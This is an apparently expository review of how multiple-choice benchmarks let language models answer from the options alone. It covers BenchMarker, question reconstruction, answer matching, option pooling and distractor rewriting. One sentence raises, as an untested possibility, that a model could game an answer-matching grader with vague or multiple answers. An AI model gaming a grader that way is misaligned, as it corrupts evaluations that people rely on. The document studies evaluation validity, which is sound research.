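A model can find the right answer without seeing the question in at least three ways. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) illustrates two of them with an item whose options include a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. It might also infer from the options that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. Third, a model may have memorized the item from its training data.

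To test for memorisation, the 2024 study gave models the question with options that didn't help identify the correct letter. In one version all four options were the correct answer, in another all four were blank, and in a third the options were omitted. A model could name the right letter only if it had memorised it. Accuracy rose above the baseline for only one combination of model, benchmark and version, and only slightly. This is evidence against exact memorisation of the items. However, a model that remembered an answer's wording but not its letter would fail this test and could still recognise the answer in an ordinary choices-only test.

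Balepur and colleagues then asked whether the cues were in single options or in the relations between them. They showed a model one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. To compare the results with ordinary accuracy, they gave each item a score:

- If the model accepted no options, the score was 0.25, as for a random guess.
- If it accepted some options but not the correct one, the score was 0.
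- If it accepted the correct option, the score was 1 divided by the number of options accepted.

On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower when they saw one option at a time than when they saw all the options together. A preference for certain words in an answer, the kind of cue Niven and Kao counted, therefore cannot explain the whole result. The models must also have compared the options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested scored higher with one option at a time. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the style of a single option may show which of them wrote it.

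To test whether models can infer the missing question from the answer options, the researchers had them write the question and then answer it. Models were about as accurate this way as when they chose an answer directly. The researchers also examined 43 cases in which Llama 2 had chosen the right answer on ARC and written a question that one of the options answered. In 42% of these, its question had the same meaning as the real one.

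The 2025 study looked for all of these strategies in models' written reasoning. One author read and categorized 180 traces from ARC, 60 each from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 235B. The models recalled facts, eliminated false statements, noted what several options had in common and guessed the missing question. They also used shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were less common in the traces that led to right answers, but on MMLU no strategy predicted success.

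When a model guessed the question and got the answer right, its question matched the real one in 83% of cases on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it got the answer wrong. Balepur and colleagues conclude that models often succeed from the choices alone by using skills the test is meant to measure. The figures fit that account, but they would look similar if a model first chose an answer from a cue and then made up a question to suit it. A question made up to suit the right answer is more likely to match the real one than one made up to suit a wrong answer.

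The traces also may not reveal how a model chose. The researchers altered 42 items, for instance by duplicating the correct answer or replacing it with nonsense such as "banana". In every case the models either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. But a duplicated option is hard to miss, whereas a slight preference for longer answers could affect a choice without appearing in the reasoning. The researchers treat the traces as soft evidence.

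### BenchMarker

BenchMarker is a toolkit that turns the distinction between cues and inference into an automatic check. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see only the options, reason step by step and choose an answer.
2. They then guess what the question was.
3. A judge, also a language model, compares the guessed question with the real one.
4. BenchMarker takes a majority vote of the three models, and flags the item if they chose the right answer but their question did not match.

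The toolkit also checks whether an item appears online and whether it breaks any of 19 rules that educators use for writing multiple-choice questions. Balepur and colleagues applied it to up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. These are the results for nine of them:

| Benchmark | Solved from options alone | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
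| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |
| AQuA | 22% | 20% |
| CommonsenseQA | 14% | 4% |
| All 12 benchmarks | 49% | 12% |

The models answered about half of all items correctly from the choices alone, but BenchMarker flagged only about an eighth of the items as containing shortcuts. The researchers conclude that choices-only accuracy greatly overstates how common shortcuts are.

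When given the question as well as the options, ten models averaged 84.5% accuracy on items that the vote had solved from the options alone and 69.0% on the rest. They averaged about 77% on both flagged and unflagged items, and removing the flagged items did not change their ranking.

Models given the full item could exploit the flagged shortcuts without scoring higher on the flagged items. Those items may be harder than average, since three strong models failed to infer their questions, and the extra difficulty could hide a benefit from cues. The high accuracy on items solved from the options alone also need not come from cues, because an item whose question is easy to guess is probably easy to answer.

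Some flags also result from lucky guesses. If three models guessed independently on items with four options, at least two would choose the right answer 16% of the time, and the questions they made up would rarely match. If the models tended to guess alike, the figure would approach 25%. AQuA consists of algebra problems with five options, so a single model guessing at random would score 20%. The vote solved only 22% of AQuA items from the options, and BenchMarker flagged 20%, so most of those flags could be lucky guesses.

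The check can also miss cues, because a model that can guess the question may not have used that guess to choose its answer. The options in TruthfulQA usually name their subject, which makes the question easy to guess. BenchMarker flagged only 6% of TruthfulQA items, but Turner and Kurzeja had answered 73% of their TruthfulQA sample correctly by choosing the odd one out. BenchMarker would not flag an item if the model used this rule and then guessed the question correctly.

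To validate GPT-5 as the judge, a human annotator labelled 271 items, and GPT-5 agreed with 82% of the labels. A judge that always answered "not flawed" would have agreed with 64%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. A second annotator agreed with the first on 84% of a smaller sample, so the judge agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. However, the annotators decided only whether the guessed question matched the real one, not whether the options contained a cue, so the agreement does not confirm that flagged items contain one.

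### Why the flagged share is not coverage

BenchMarker's flagged share and Niven and Kao's coverage are both percentages of a dataset, but they count different items. Coverage counts every item to which one stated rule applies, whether or not the rule gives the right answer. BenchMarker has no stated rule and counts the items a model answers correctly without the question, except those where the model guessed the question. The correct answers it counts may come from a different cue in each item or from luck.

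In that respect the flagged share is closer to support, which is coverage multiplied by productivity. Suppose a model answered ARCT by choosing the warrant with "not" and picked at random when that cue did not apply. "Not" has a coverage of 0.64 and a productivity of 0.61, so the model would get 39% of the items right by following the cue and another 18% by chance. If it never guessed the missing claim and reason, BenchMarker's rule would flag all 57%. By comparison, the cue's coverage is 64%, and following it would raise accuracy 7 points above chance.

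The flagged share also depends on the choice of models. When a single model replaced the vote, the share was 13% for Gemini, 17% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude. Coverage depends only on the dataset and the rule.

### Reconstructing medical questions

Medical exam questions are harder to infer from their options, because many describe a particular patient at length. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) showed twelve models the options of 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. A judge model accepted a reconstruction if it asked the same thing as the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed the most questions (26.8%), followed by GPT-5.6 Luna (25.9%), and Llama 3.1 8B reconstructed the fewest (9.3%).

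The researchers used reconstruction as an indirect measure of memorisation. They reasoned that a model that had never seen a specific case would have little to work from. Their follow-up checks suggest that the models inferred the cases rather than remembered them. Another language model reviewed 120 accepted reconstructions twice, and both times judged that the same 107 could have come from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither review found a reconstruction that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. This evidence is limited because the models doing the reconstruction had been told not to invent patient details.

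In a separate check, the models had to complete 180 questions after seeing only the first half of each. Telling them which benchmark a question came from did not help on average, as it should have if they had memorised the benchmarks. Fewer than 1% of the completions matched the original text nearly word for word.

When the models had both the question and the options, they correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. The gap probably arises because some questions are easier both to reconstruct and to answer, rather than because familiarity with a question helps. When different models were compared on the same question, those that had reconstructed it were no more likely to answer it correctly than those that had not.

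### Removing the options

The most direct fix is to hide the options and let the model write its own answer. A second model then compares this answer with the correct one, a method Chandak and colleagues call answer matching. The second model only has to recognise whether the two answers mean the same thing, without solving the problem itself.

They tested the method on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check, and measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Answer matching with Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 0.97. Multiple-choice results on the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because models chose the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. DeepSeek V3, a far larger model, scored 0.72 when it judged answers without seeing the correct one and 0.98 when the correct answer was provided.

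On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, answer matching with recent models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Hiding the options also changed how models ranked. Answer matching cost no more to run than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they had no options.

However, many multiple-choice questions are too vague or have more than one correct answer without their options. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions, which cut the set by more than half and left a larger share of science and engineering questions. They did not test whether a model could exploit the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

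Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from their medical questions without such a filter, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Shortcuts don't explain all of this drop. A model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 63.2%, so random guessing could explain about 12 of the 31 points. Recognising an answer is also easier than recalling it, and some questions have more than one correct answer once the options are removed. For example, one question asks which of the following is "a tool used in gene editing". The expected answer is CRISPR, but other gene-editing tools would be just as correct.

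### Pooling the options

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fix that keeps the answer options and needs no judge. It combines the options from several questions about the same passage, image or topic into one list. The model must assign one option to each question and can use each option only once.

With N questions and M options in the list, the probability of guessing every answer in the group is:

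(M − N)! / M!

Five questions with four options each give a list of 20 options, so the probability of guessing all five answers correctly is 1 in 1,860,480. The probability would be 1 in 1,024 if the guesser answered the same five questions separately.

Eltahir and colleagues tested eighteen models on eight benchmarks in all, and every model found pooling harder. These are some of the results for QuALITY, which asks about long passages:

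| Model | Multiple choice | Pooled | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 11.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 |

They call the lost points the elimination credit, because a model that can identify the right answer should find it in either list, while one that only rules out three weak options will do worse on a longer list. To check whether the length of the list itself lowered scores, they replaced all the wrong options with correct answers from unrelated groups. Every text model then scored at least as well on QuALITY as it had with four options.

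Ruling out a statement that contradicts the passage is a legitimate way to answer, so the elimination credit doesn't measure spurious cues. The credit is also too large if an option written for one question happens to answer another. The researchers used three models to look for such cases.

But pooling does make cues in the options less useful. Suppose the correct answer were always recognisable by its style. With four options per question, a model could score 100% without reading any questions. In a pool of 20 options from five questions, it could identify the five correct answers but not which question each belonged to. Matching them at random would get 20% right on average, which is still better than the 5% expected from picking any option at random.

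Pooling did not make the models more dependent on the passage, and they could still match questions to answers without reading it. Hiding the passage reduced accuracy on QuALITY by 56% under multiple choice and by 49% with pooling. On RACE, a set of school reading tests, it reduced accuracy by 43% and 37%, respectively.

### Rewriting the options

Benchmark designers can also replace the wrong options, known as distractors. MMLU-Pro did so with help from a language model, and average accuracy across ten models was 63%, compared with 79% on MMLU. According to the BenchMarker audit, some of the added difficulty comes from new flaws. The share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item about the change in an element's atomic number, the correct answer is "zero" and a distractor is "does not change".

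Rewriting did not remove the shortcuts either. With GPT-5 alone instead of the vote, BenchMarker flagged 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make lucky guesses much rarer, so the unchanged figure suggests that other shortcuts became more common. This agrees with Chandak and colleagues' finding that MMLU-Pro's options reveal more of the answers.

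The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, but the share with grammatical mismatches between the question and the options rose from 68% to 79%. GPT-5's flagged share rose from 31% to 34%.

Language models only partly corrected the flaws. Balepur and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B to rewrite items from TruthfulQA, giving them a list of the writing rules each item broke. The share of items that broke at least two rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the rewriting introduced a new flaw into more than half of the items.

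Even a successful repair of one item can move a cue to a wrong answer instead of removing it. An ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The 2025 study replaced the car engine with a gas stove, and Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle because it was now the odd one out. If designers repaired every item this way, the odd one out would be a wrong answer, and a model that learned to avoid it would again do better than chance.
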